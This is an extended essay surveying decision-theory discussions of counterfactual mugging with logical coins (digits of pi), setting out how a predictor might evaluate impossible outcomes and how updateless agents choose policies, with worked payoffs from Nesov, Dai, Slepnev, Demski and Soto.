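A comment under *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests a way around this. In that post, the predictor's code contains the number 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), which begins with a 2. The predictor asks for $10 if the first digit is even, and pays $9 to an agent that would have paid if it is odd. Small first digits are more common in numbers of this kind, a pattern known as Benford's law, and the post puts the chance of an even one at 39.11%. Paying is then worth

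0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57.

The post warns that the predictor might not exist if the number began with an odd digit, so the agent must also work out whether anyone would offer the bet in that impossible world. The commenter proposes that the agent instead ask why the predictor used this number, and spread probability over the others it might have used. Each of those alternatives is a possible world with ordinary mathematics, even though the predictor didn't roll a die to choose the number.

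The answer then depends on how the predictor picks its numbers. If it might have used a digit of pi instead, the reward result in that case has a probability of one half, and paying loses 50 cents on average. Paying is worthwhile overall only if the agent assigns a probability of more than about 24% to the predictor using towers of exponents. The agent no longer has to weigh an impossible world, but it has to know the predictor's method, which a fixed rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

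## How the predictor works out the outcome that did not occur

When the digit is odd, the predictor owes $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. Nobody can observe what the agent would have done, so the predictor has to work it out, and different methods of doing so give different answers about the same agent.

### Running the agent unchanged

The obvious method is to copy the agent's program, tell the copy that the digit is even, ask it for $100 and see whether it pays. In a 2009 comment thread, Wei Dai described an agent that does very well against this method. The agent can't calculate the digit in advance, but it can by the time it has to decide, and it pays only if the digit turns out to be odd.

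If the digit is odd, the copy calculates it, finds that it is odd and pays, so the agent collects $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent finds that out and keeps its $100. Its expected gain is

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000.

This is $50 more than an agent that always pays can expect, and Dai's agent never hands over any money. Dai saw no reason why an agent shouldn't act on its own calculation if doing so wins in both cases. Nesov's September post grew out of his reply.

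### Altering the agent's program

Nesov's answer was that plain simulation settles the wrong question. The copy pays because the digit is odd, but the bet is about what the agent would do if it were even. He illustrated this in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* with the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, and a one-line version of Dai's agent:

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

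Here Pi(n) calculates the nth digit and Is_Odd tests the result. With n = 10,001, the test returns "true" and the program pays. Nesov's predictor doesn't run this program. It first replaces the whole test with "false", the result the test would return for an even digit, and then runs what is left:

`if(false) then Give("$100");`

The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no prize when the digit is odd. The agent still refuses to pay when the digit is even, so its expected gain falls from $5,000 to zero. Comparing the other simple policies in the same way shows how much their expected gains depend on the alteration.

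| Agent's policy | Expected gain if the predictor runs the program unchanged | Expected gain if it alters the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the test finds an odd digit | $5,000 | $0 |
| Pay only if the test finds an even digit | −$50 | $4,950 |

The agent in the last row would pay in exactly the case the bet is about. A predictor that uses plain simulation would withhold the prize from this agent and give it to the one that would refuse to pay.

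In Nesov's method, the predictor edits the agent's program, so the method doesn't require an impossible world. Someone asked what the predictor would do with an agent programmed to pay if a contradiction is provable. The reply was that the predictor replaces the program's call to Pi(10000) with 7, "which gives perfectly good code", rather than making the 10,000th digit of pi equal 7. The altered program then runs under ordinary arithmetic, where, as far as anyone knows, there is no contradiction to find.

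This also gives a definite answer for an agent that always verifies the digit, the case that the 2012 commenter thought was undefined. If the predictor alters the check so that it reports an even digit, the rest of the program determines whether the agent pays.

An agent that knows this has to doubt its own check, and a commenter on Nesov's post argued that this doubt is a reason to pay. Suppose the check shows an even digit. The agent may be the original, in which case the digit really is even, or it may be the altered copy, in which case the digit is odd and paying earns the original $10,000. It can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit. An agent that reasons this way can still believe that a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise. Nesov answered that he would no longer separate uncertainty about mathematics from uncertainty about what one's own program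 will do, since an agent can have its full source code and still not know how it will behave.

### Finding the digit in the agent's code

The test in Nesov's example is easy to find, but he acknowledged that a real agent's test might be buried in obfuscated machine code, with no separate piece for the predictor to replace. A physical coin doesn't raise this difficulty, since the predictor only has to change the message. Nesov suggested that the predictor use the meaning of the question to identify what to change, altering whatever part of the agent corresponds to the words "if the digit is even". This suggestion doesn't explain how the predictor would find that part.

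One commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Anyone using the school method of multiplication would say 38, because that method uses 3 × 3 once, for the units digit. A computer working in binary may never use 3 × 3. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", because the question makes sense only if the fact has a particular place in the system being asked about. He thought changing a digit of pi was manageable because little of an agent's other knowledge depends on it, whereas making 1 an even number would mean changing far more.

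Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a similar search in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They want an agent to recognise every copy of its own decision procedure in the world around it, and ask whether it could still do so if a copy were disguised or written in another programming language. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always produce the same output, so a predictor that runs on an ordinary computer will sometimes miss a disguised test.

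If the predictor finds the right place, it still has to choose which even digit to put there. Suppose an agent would pay on 0, 2, 6 or 8 but has some objection to 4. If the predictor replaces the 5 with an 8, it will conclude that the agent would have paid, but if it uses a 4, it will conclude that the agent would have refused.

The predictor must also choose which facts to hold fixed. The 10,000th and 10,001st digits are 8 and 5, one even and one odd. To imagine the 10,001st as even, the predictor could keep the 8 and give up the fact that the two digits differ in parity, or keep that fact and make the 10,000th digit odd. Keeping the 8 seems much more natural, but it is harder to say why. The choice matters because an agent that looks at both digits might pay in one version and refuse in the other.

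The commenter who had asked about a bet on the number 0 thought such choices were unavoidable and concluded that no decision procedure is guaranteed to remain unchanged in every problem of this kind. An agent that knew the predictor's source code and expected the bet would rewrite its own program to get the answer it wanted from that predictor. A predictor that used another method might require a different rewrite.

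### Telling the agent a false digit

A predictor that treats the digit as a message doesn't need to search for anything, because a program has some response to the input "the digit is even" whether or not the digit is even. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, a LessWrong post from September 2020, takes this approach.

A definite response isn't necessarily the right one to reward. In 2013 one commenter recommended using a calculator and paying only if the predictor's announcement turns out to be false. An agent that does this is the same as Dai's agent. It refuses the real request, but the predictor's model of it pays when given the false announcement, so its expected gain is $5,000. To avoid rewarding this agent, the predictor must prevent the model from checking or alter the results of the check, which again requires searching through the code.

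The 2020 post applies its method to a symmetric bet. The predictor asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other parity. An agent that always pays is certain to net $9,900, and one that never pays gets nothing. The post takes this as a reason to pay in Counterfactual Mugging too. One reply objected that someone could pay in the symmetric bet simply because paying is better given the actual digit, and still refuse in the original, where it isn't. The objection seems right. An agent that can check the digit can also get more than $9,900. It would collect the full $10,000 every time if it refused after true announcements and paid after false ones.

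The same reply offered a card game with no Omega in it. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then gives his honest probability that the card is low. Alice wants that probability to be as high as possible. Showing a low card gets her the best result, but if she always does this, Bob knows that a hidden card is high. She does best by never showing a card, which gives her a worse result with a low card but a better one with a high card. If the cards come from a pseudorandom sequence that neither player can predict, they work as a logical coin. Bob only needs to know Alice's strategy, and never has to imagine that the sequence was different. The post's author answered that in a single game Alice has little reason to hide a low card unless Bob is good at predicting her, but agreed that his prediction would always be about something coherent.

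Dai thought that his bargaining problem with the staple maximizer also avoided the difficulty, since the predictor there doesn't reward anyone for a predicted choice. The agent still has to consider how the staple maximizer would have treated it if the digit had been different, but Dai counted that as part of solving the problem. In Counterfactual Mugging, even stating the problem requires specifying the predictor's method.

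### Comparing the lengths of proofs

The predictor could also try to prove what the agent would do on an even digit. But if the digit is odd, a predictor that assumes it is even can prove both that the agent would have paid and that it would have refused, because a contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion). One commenter gave an example in 2013: if 1 equalled 0, the predictor would presumably have handed over every possible sum of money at once.

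Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the conditional is true whatever B is. Timothy Williamson defends that result, while Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds, some of which are closer to ours than others. The debate continues, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites work from both sides.

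Soares and Fallenstein show how explosion can mislead a program that looks for the best choice. The program must find the best option for an agent whose code always picks Low. The options High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. The program searches for a proof that some option leads to 3, then 2, then 1. But it is provable in arithmetic that this agent doesn't pick Med, so "if the agent picks Med, the result is 3" is provable too. The program may therefore recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true.

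*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a decision theory that relies on such claims, calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". It notes that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that may well be impossible. The comparison doesn't quite fit the predictor, because mathematicians haven't settled the conjecture and would stop asking what follows from its being false if they proved it. The predictor already knows the digit when it has to work out what would follow if the digit were different.

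Vladimir Slepnev suggested a way around explosion in the 2012 thread, building on another commenter's idea that the predictor could check the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit separately from the part that acts on the answer. His more general rule is to compare the lengths of the proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accept the statement with the shorter proof.

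If an agent always pays and the digit is odd, proving that it pays if the digit is even requires only reading its program. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even takes far longer, because it requires calculating the digit, finding that it is odd, and then using the principle of explosion. The predictor therefore concludes that the agent would have paid. For Dai's agent, the short proof shows that it refuses, because its program tests for an odd digit and that test fails when the digit is assumed to be even.

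The predictor no longer has to find the test in the code, because it can use any proof about the whole program instead. But it needs a short proof that the agent's procedure calculates digits of pi, and a well-disguised procedure might not have one.

In a later discussion, Slepnev explained why the rule gives only one answer. Suppose a proof of a lines showed that the agent pays if the digit is even, and a proof of b lines showed that the agent refuses if the digit is even. Together they would prove, in little more than a + b lines, that the digit is odd. If every proof that the digit is odd is much longer than that, the two short proofs can't both exist. He called the definition approximate and said that it fails in edge cases.

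A commenter raised one such case, in which the digit's parity has a very short proof and the agent cannot give the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" a shorter one. The predictor might then conclude that an agent willing to pay would have refused, and the commenter saw no reason to penalise the agent for that. The reply was that the outcome of a logical coin may have to be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were as simple as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the result before it could commit to paying, and would have had no reason to do so.

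Another comment noted that proof lengths depend on the starting axioms, because an axiom needs no proof. If a predictor has calculated that the digit is odd and may use that result as an axiom, it can prove in a couple of lines that anything would follow if the digit were even. To apply Slepnev's rule, the predictor has to reason from axioms that leave out a result it already knows.

### Sampling random proofs

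*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which Slepnev wrote the following year, turns the comparison of lengths into probabilities. The workshop participants had first tried a different approach, in which each theory had a "quality" between 0 and 1, the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test. Each statement received the quality of the highest-quality theory containing it, and A counterfactually implied B if "A and B" had the same quality as A.

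That definition failed for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the axioms don't settle. Adding either the consistency statement or its negation gives a theory of quality 1, so the axioms would counterfactually imply both.

The version that survived starts by generating random proofs, with longer ones less likely, and throwing out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "X implies Y" works as an arrow from X to Y. To find out what would follow from X, one takes the arrows that start at X and end in one of the answers of interest, and sees what share of the probability goes to each. If an answer has a single proof and its length is L₁, while the rival answers have proofs of lengths L₂, L₃ and so on, its probability is

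P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …),

where P(L) is the chance of generating a proof of length L.

For example, suppose each extra symbol halves that chance. If the proof that the agent pays on an even digit has 1,000 symbols and the proof that it refuses has 1,020, the odds that it would have paid are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1. If the proof that it refuses has only 1,002 symbols, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and a small change in notation could alter the verdict.

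The sampling also works in the inconsistent theories to which the post's agent gives weight. If every proof of the contradiction is long, random proofs will seldom reach it. The post's decision algorithm, UDT1.5, combines the results from all the weighted theories to judge the agent's options. Slepnev thought that an agent choosing an act probably needs the same kind of reasoning as a predictor working out an impossible result. An agent that knows its own program has to work out what would follow from acts that the program won't choose. Some proofs about these acts first simulate the agent to show that it doesn't choose them, and any result then follows by explosion. The sampling gives such proofs little weight when they are long.

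### Agents that detect the alteration

An agent might try to detect whether the predictor has altered it. Suppose it calculates the digit by two unrelated methods and pays only if the answers differ. In reality the answers always agree, so the agent never pays. If the predictor changes only one answer, the altered copy sees a disagreement and pays, and the real agent collects $10,000 when the digit is odd. This agent does as well as Dai's agent did against plain simulation.

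A commenter proposed a more ambitious detector, in which the agent runs a separate program that searches for proofs connecting the digit with as many other mathematical facts as it can. If the program finds a contradiction, the agent concludes that it is in the predictor's altered version and pays. Otherwise it refuses. The commenter suggested that a detector might work even against Omega, but doubted that just recalculating the digit would be enough.

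Whether such detectors work depends on how much the predictor alters. In the 2013 discussion, one participant had assumed that calculators would still work as they do in the real world. If the predictor changed every calculator, he argued, no agent, however clever, could detect that it was in the impossible situation. The part of a mind that checks a digit is itself a calculator, and he saw no reason for the predictor to alter that part but leave a pocket calculator alone, unless everyone was assuming an unstated cut-off.

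Slepnev's definition has no cut-off. If one can easily prove that a device displays the digit, then assuming that the digit is even implies that the device displays an even digit, whether the device is inside or outside the agent. An agent with two methods therefore sees them agree. Another reply said that nobody modifies the calculators, and that the predictor only interprets the same situation under a different assumption. But somebody else had asked how one could know that a second calculation would give the same result in an inconsistent world, "rather than blow up the calculator or something". Slepnev's rule can settle this when there is a short proof that the second method works, but otherwise it leaves the question open.

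### Editing what the agent knows

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one participant proposed a version of Nesov's idea of altering the agent that uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The predictor would draw such a graph of the agent's mind, edit the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that depends on it, and see whether the agent pays. The participant thought one should obviously pay on that definition, and he didn't understand the confusion.

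The respondent asked for an algorithm that could turn an arbitrary mind into a causal graph, and suggested trying it on something simple, such as the early language model GPT-2. The respondent suspected there was no simple or unique way to do this. If so, the right choice would depend on the details of the predictor's method. An agent might be able to trick the predictor, or might have to modify itself into something the method could handle, and would need to weigh the drawbacks of either.

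The person who proposed the edit agreed that it depends on what the predictor does, and hadn't tried to formalise the idea. For a simple agent, one could list its mathematical beliefs separately and treat them as inputs. The predictor might also edit far more than one digit, giving the agent memories in which pi has always begun 3.15. A third participant doubted that anyone could fully formalise such reasoning and expected some subjectivity to remain.

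*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attempts to define graphs of this kind for mathematical facts. It would infer the arrows from which facts stop being informative about each other once others are known, much as statisticians infer ordinary causal graphs from data. Doing this with facts that are already known requires recovering a state of ignorance, and the post suggests rewinding a logical inductor to an earlier day. When the agent considers an act, it forgets everything it has learned that depends on that act.

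According to the post, an agent that reasons this way still doesn't pay in Counterfactual Mugging with a logical coin unless it has a separate policy of keeping earlier commitments. This is presumably because the digit doesn't depend on the agent's act, so the agent never forgets it and sees only a loss of $100. The post's approach also has the problem with calculators. To handle a different puzzle, it needs a correction that separates arguments the agent evaluates internally from the output of an external calculator, a boundary the post calls "arbitrary and ugly".

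### How much depends on the method

An agent that always pays doesn't use the digit, so the predictor normally reaches the same answer whether it runs the agent's program, alters it, gives it a false message or proves things about it. These methods give different answers mainly for agents that check the digit first.

Suppose such an agent pays only if it can tell that the digit is really odd although the predictor has said it is even. Let d be its probability that the predictor's version of it will be able to tell, either because the predictor runs the program unchanged or because the alteration leaves in something that reveals the digit is odd. The agent pays nothing in reality and collects the prize only if the predictor's version can tell, so this policy is worth $5,000d. Always paying is worth $4,950, so the policy is better only if d is above 0.99.

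At Nesov's stakes, an agent should try to outwit the predictor only if it is almost certain of the predictor's method. If the prize were $120 instead, always paying would be worth $10 and trying to outwit the predictor would be worth $60d, where d is the chance of success, so the attempt would be justified at any chance above one in six.

The comparison assumes that an agent that always pays will get the prize. If the predictor's answer is partly arbitrary, as the commenter under Nesov's post argued, the agent should ask how much a policy of paying improves its chances of getting the prize. Let c be the probability that the predictor rewards an agent that always pays, minus the probability that it rewards one that never pays. A policy of paying changes the expected gain by 5,000c − 50, so it is worthwhile if c is above 0.01. With the $120 prize, the change is 60c − 50, so c has to be above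 five-sixths. If the predictor's answer doesn't depend on the agent's program at all, c is zero and there is no reason to pay, however large the prize is.

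## Whose ignorance counts, and at what time

The millionth digit of pi can serve as a fair coin for someone without a computer, but not for someone who has just looked it up. The same agent can be ignorant of the digit on Monday and know it on Tuesday. If the predictor asks for $100 on Tuesday and the agent pays, the agent is acting on a probability of one half that it no longer holds. That probability has to come from somebody's ignorance at some time, and the obvious candidates are the agent on Monday, the people who built the agent, and the predictor.

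### Writing a stronger successor

Slepnev argued in 2012 that the earlier ignorance should decide. He published the argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* and gave a slightly fuller version in the comments under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. The AI that writes a program to play for it comes in at the second of six steps:

1. An agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
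2. Committing yourself is like writing a successor, so imagine an AI that must write a program to face Counterfactual Mugging in its place.
3. Only the program will be able to calculate the digit, but its winnings and losses go to the AI.
4. The program has only one thing to decide, so the AI supplies a single bit: pay if asked, or refuse.
5. Supplying the bit amounts to taking or declining a bet that the digit is odd.
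6. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half takes the bet, so the program must pay when asked, whatever it has proved about the digit.

Steps 2 to 6 only establish what the AI should write. Extending the conclusion to an agent that nobody wrote for the purpose requires step 1. Slepnev recognized this difference, and thought a fixed logical prior was very likely the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but that Dai's question of which decision theory to follow himself seemed much harder. Someone in the thread asked for a proof that following step 1 is always at least as good as not following it. No such proof exists, because an environment could punish agents for committing themselves.

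Nesov objected to step 4. The program will be able to calculate the digit, so the AI could give it a rule that depends on the digit, which would take more than one bit. Slepnev first conceded that this defeated his argument, then withdrew the concession. The predictor asks for payment only if the digit is even, so a program that pays "if asked and the digit is even" behaves exactly like one that pays if asked. Nesov accepted that one bit was enough but thought the bit should be "refuse", since a request reveals that the digit is even and that there is no $10,000 to win. But the AI writes the program before any request, when by its own estimate writing "refuse" lowers its expected winnings by $4,950.

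*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a related result about agents that choose a whole policy using their prior, the probabilities they start with. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. An agent that calculates the digit and then refuses to pay has no such guarantee, because on Monday it would have preferred to turn itself into an agent that pays.

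Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem very satisfying, because their agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Slepnev's AI can foresee the one choice that matters in the bet, but a real successor with more computing power would face many other choices that its author couldn't work out in advance.

### The bargain over paperclips

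Slepnev was responding to Dai's bargaining problem, in which a staple maximizer asks an agent that values paperclips to hand over the universe it controls because a digit of pi is odd. The agent has checked the digit for itself. It gets 10^10 paperclips by keeping the universe, but if the two had agreed to swap before either knew the digit, it would have had an even chance of 10^20.

Dai asked how far back such reasoning may go, and whether the agent should also honour a deal it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. His practical example was two people who are building an AI together and don't know how efficiently it will serve each person's goals. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more.

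Nesov replied that the agent should keep the universe, based on what the two parties both know rather than what either knew earlier. Two players who see opposite results of a physical coin can coordinate only by choosing a joint policy from their shared knowledge, which excludes the result. But both players can calculate a digit of pi, so their shared knowledge includes it. The joint policy then gives weight only to the world in which the digit is odd. The other side has nothing to offer, so the agent keeps the whole universe.

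A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supports this by comparing boxes with calculators. An agent that looks into a box usually learns which of many possible worlds it is in, since the box is full in some and empty in others. A working calculator gives the same answer in every world, so an agent that reads it learns something about the whole collection.

Dai answered by moving the offer earlier, so that the predictor explains the arrangement while the agent still can't calculate the digit, and lets it rewrite itself. At that point, becoming an agent that will hand over the universe looks far better than staying as it is. Nesov admitted that he was confused and no longer knew the right decision. Learning the digit seemed to make the players worse off whichever way it came out, and that didn't sound right to him. In a later comment he went back to his first answer,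 reasoning that a winner gives something away only while it doesn't know it has won, so it isn't puzzling that an informed winner keeps everything. He withdrew that answer again in an edit to the comment.

His original criterion clearly specifies whose ignorance counts, since a fact can serve as a coin only if the parties can't both calculate it. But an agent that follows this criterion would have paid a little earlier to stop following it.

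### A digit worth calculating

An agent that always acted on its early ignorance would do badly in a straight bet on the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* therefore tests whether an agent can calculate the digit in the straight bet and still pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

A straight bet with the same numbers pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and costs $100 if it is even. An agent that accepts without calculating the digit can expect $4,950. One that calculates it and accepts only if it is odd can expect $5,000, because it avoids the loss. But suppose an agent gives equal weight to a theory in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even, and chooses between the acts "accept" and "decline". Accepting is worth more to it than declining, so it accepts without calculating and fails the test.

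Slepnev's algorithm, UDT1.5, passes by choosing a program to run instead of an act, an idea he took from an earlier proposal of Dai's called UDT2. The agent looks for the program with the highest expected payoff, runs it, and does whatever it outputs. For the expected payoffs, the agent samples proofs from the weighted theories about what would follow if it ran each program. (He chose the number 1.5 so as not to use up a major version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.)

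| Program | Worth in the straight bet | Worth in Counterfactual Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, or pay if asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Decline, or refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, then accept or pay only if odd | $5,000 | $0 |

The agent doesn't need to know the digit to calculate the expected value of $5,000. In the theory where the digit is odd, a short proof shows that the last program will find an odd digit, accept the straight bet and win $10,000. In the theory where it is even, a proof of similar length shows that the program will decline and lose nothing. The agent then runs the program, which calculates the actual digit.

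In Counterfactual Mugging, the same program behaves like the agent Dai described in 2009, so it is worth nothing unless the predictor runs it unchanged. If the predictor did that, UDT1.5 would choose this program in both bets.

UDT1.5 thus uses the early ignorance only to compare programs, and the chosen program may use anything it can calculate. In the workshop notes, the agent inherits the weights from creators who couldn't calculate the digit. If the creators had known that the digit was even, they would have put all the weight on one theory, and their agent would refuse to pay. The notes specify only "a suitable prior", which leaves open how much mathematics the creators should have done before choosing it.

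### Choosing the policy on an early day

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns that question into the choice of a function. Its agent takes its probabilities from the daily prices of a logical inductor. To act on day n, the agent uses the prices of a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the prices of day n. If f(n) = log(n), for example, an agent acting on day one million chooses its policy from the prices of about day 14.

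This agent eventually pays in Counterfactual Mugging, as long as the coin is too hard for the inductor on day f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent chooses earlier and so pays on easier coins, but its policies take longer to become reasonable. Day 14 is early enough for this to be a serious worry, because a logical inductor can give nonsensical probabilities on any finite number of days and still satisfy its definition. Demski thought the trade-off was real, since an agent that pays on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He called the scheme a dirty hack that gives no guidance on choosing f.

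Two suggestions in the comments are meant to avoid this choice. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for bets of this kind at the start and settle its answer as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise such a bet. Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage, in which the agent would use the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use those of day f(n). If f is the logarithm and n is a million, the first decision depends on the prices of day 2 or 3. *Predictable Exploration* discusses a similar hierarchy of stages and asks which stage is the earliest that anyone would be willing to give power to.

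Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, answered that extra stages protect better against learning too much but make the earliest stage's decisions sillier. He considers the general problem unsolvable. In his view, "too early" just means that the agent has learned too little, and "too late" that it has learned too much. The agent could know in advance which facts to learn first only if it had already thought about them or had been lucky in its prior.

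Soto's argument shows that no rule can be perfect in every case, but some rules could still work well on the bets an agent is likely to meet. He acknowledges this and recommends considering the human prior and the situations we actually face.

### Bets in which the moment matters

Demski points out in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) that the moment from which an agent chooses its policy matters much less in some problems than in others. In one problem where it matters less, a weak predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a second, smaller prize. A stronger agent can calculate what the predictor did and is then tempted to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. An agent that chooses its policy from an earlier standpoint takes one box and finds it full, so it gains in the situation it is actually in. Demski calls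 such cases "all-upside".

Counterfactual Mugging is "mixed-upside", in that the agent hands over $100 and the gain goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. The case for paying therefore depends on the prior. Demski wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the bet and acts randomly. He sees no natural line between the two. His example is a coin based on whether a large number is prime. It is unclear how many of the known shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use.

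If the coin is an odd number near 10^100 and "prime" brings the reward at Nesov's stakes, paying has an expected loss at first. Ruling out 3 as a factor turns that loss into an expected gain, and ruling out 5 as well doubles the gain to about $64. An agent that fixes its policy before these checks refuses, one that waits for them pays, and one that waits for a full test already knows the result. With a distant digit of pi, the agent can fix its policy at any time after it understands the bet and before it calculates the digit, because no known quick check moves the probability away from one half.

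### Knowing that a digit is hard

To use that interval, the agent must have some idea that the digit is hard. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* showed what goes wrong if the agent has to prove this. In his model, the agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent, and settling the coin takes a long proof. On the reward result, the predictor pays $10,000 if it finds a medium proof that the agent pays on the result where it is asked to. The agent adds each act's payoffs on the two results and picks the act with the highest total it can prove.

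A short proof shows that paying brings −$100 on one result and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could look better only if the agent could prove that the predictor rewards agents that refuse. That would require a medium-length proof of how the coin falls. By assumption no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

The commenter thought this success was hollow, because only people outside the model know that the coin is hard. The agent can't rule out a medium proof that the coin falls on the reward result. If there were one, the predictor could prove anything about the result that didn't occur, and would reward every agent, including those that refuse. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. More generally, an agent too weak to calculate a digit also can't prove that no easy calculation exists.

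The reply was that an agent can make a good guess without a proof, using cryptographic assumptions or experience with similar problems. A logical inductor's prices could express such a guess. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends them for a similar purpose, when an agent needs a degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before it has found a proof. The reply added that if the agent can't tell whether the coin is hard, it is right to give some weight to the possibility that the coin is easy.

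At Nesov's stakes, that weight can be very large. Even if an easy coin would lead the predictor to reward everyone on the reward result, paying is worthwhile as long as the agent gives the coin more than a 1% chance of being hard. The commenter accepted that good guesses would make the problem much easier. The agent could spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program and then run it, which would also handle the straight bet. But the next reply raised the choice of f again, because a very short deliberation may pick a terrible program.

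### The predictor's ignorance

The predictor may also not have known whether the statement was true, at least when it chose it. One participant in the same thread considered a predictor that asks for $1 and says it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The second prime is 3, and the agent would have to forget a great deal of arithmetic before 3 and 4 seemed equally likely. The participant suggested that the agent use its real uncertainty about how the predictor came to choose this fact, instead of trying to forget the arithmetic.

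Someone objected that this lets the predictor's beliefs decide. An agent chooses its policy using its own prior because it then has no reason to rewrite itself, and it loses this advantage if it uses another being's prior. The predictor might offer $1 million in a world that the predictor considers likely but the agent considers incredibly unlikely, and ask for $10 in the real one. At those stakes, the agent should refuse if it thinks the result that brings the reward has a probability below about 1 in 100,000, whatever the predictor believes.

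The objector then reconsidered, imagining a predictor that copies the agent and gives the copy a prior on which the strange world is likely. The copy's answer decides whether the original gets the $1 million, so the original has a reason to cooperate with it. Even so, no agent can do well in general against a predictor that can rewrite minds arbitrarily. The first participant came to agree that one probably shouldn't pay over the second prime, unless the predictor does dramatic editing of this kind.

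The predictor's knowledge is still evidence about how it chose the coin, and the agent can use that evidence without giving up its own prior.

### The same digit every week

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines that the predictor repeats its offer every week, using the same digit of pi each time. If the digit comes out one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week, forever. If it had come out the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the $100. An agent that always judges the offer from the same moment of ignorance pays every time, because the stakes are the same each week. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000 for the sake of a world in which pi is different, and Demski expects many readers to feel uneasy by then.

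He offers one way out, called Eventual Learning, in which the moment moves forward. In week t, the agent chooses its policy using what it knew in an earlier week f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the predictor first asks in week 10, and the agent learns the digit's parity from the request. If f(t) is t/2, the agent starts acting on that knowledge in week 20, after ten payments totalling $1,000. If f(t) is the square root of t, it pays through week 99 and loses $9,000. With either function, the agent pays if the predictor offers the bet only once, and eventually stops paying if the predictor keeps asking.

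An imaginary critic in the post objects that an agent with a moving moment has a reason to rewrite itself so that the moment stays fixed. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its first prior, and that a prior broad enough to learn from will contain a lot of nonsense. He imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information. An agent that always chooses from that prior will, even on Earth, refuse the predictor's bet to please the lizards, and no evidence that it is on Earth will change its policy. He concludes that an agent unsure which prior is right should want to learn that too. Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) likewise argues that consistency over time can conflict with learning at the extremes.

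Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a firm requirement, and it doesn't narrow the choice of f. But a bad prior does damage forever if the moment is fixed, whereas any particular mistake eventually stops doing damage if the moment moves.

### Learning from observations but not from calculations, or the reverse

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) extends the criticism to agents that deal with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier decision theory prompted Dai's work on updateless agents, objected in the comments that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn everything and react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his picture of agents "scared" of information had been a caricature. For him, the hard part is deciding which facts the agent's acts should depend on. Letting the act depend on the digit adds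 $50 to the expected gain in the straight bet, but in Counterfactual Mugging a program that pays only if the digit is odd gives up $4,950. UDT1.5 can distinguish these cases because someone has specified both bets. An agent facing unfamiliar bargains has to judge them from early beliefs, and Soto sees no rule that would work for every agent whatever its beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors may then commit to conflicting policies.

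Another commenter proposed that the agent be updateless only about observations and learn from its own calculations in the ordinary way. It would pay when a physical coin landed tails but refuse when it had calculated the digit of pi. This removes the need to choose an f for mathematics, and the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in a world full of logical coins, but doubted that such bets are common. An agent that expected one could commit itself beforehand, for example by building another agent to play.

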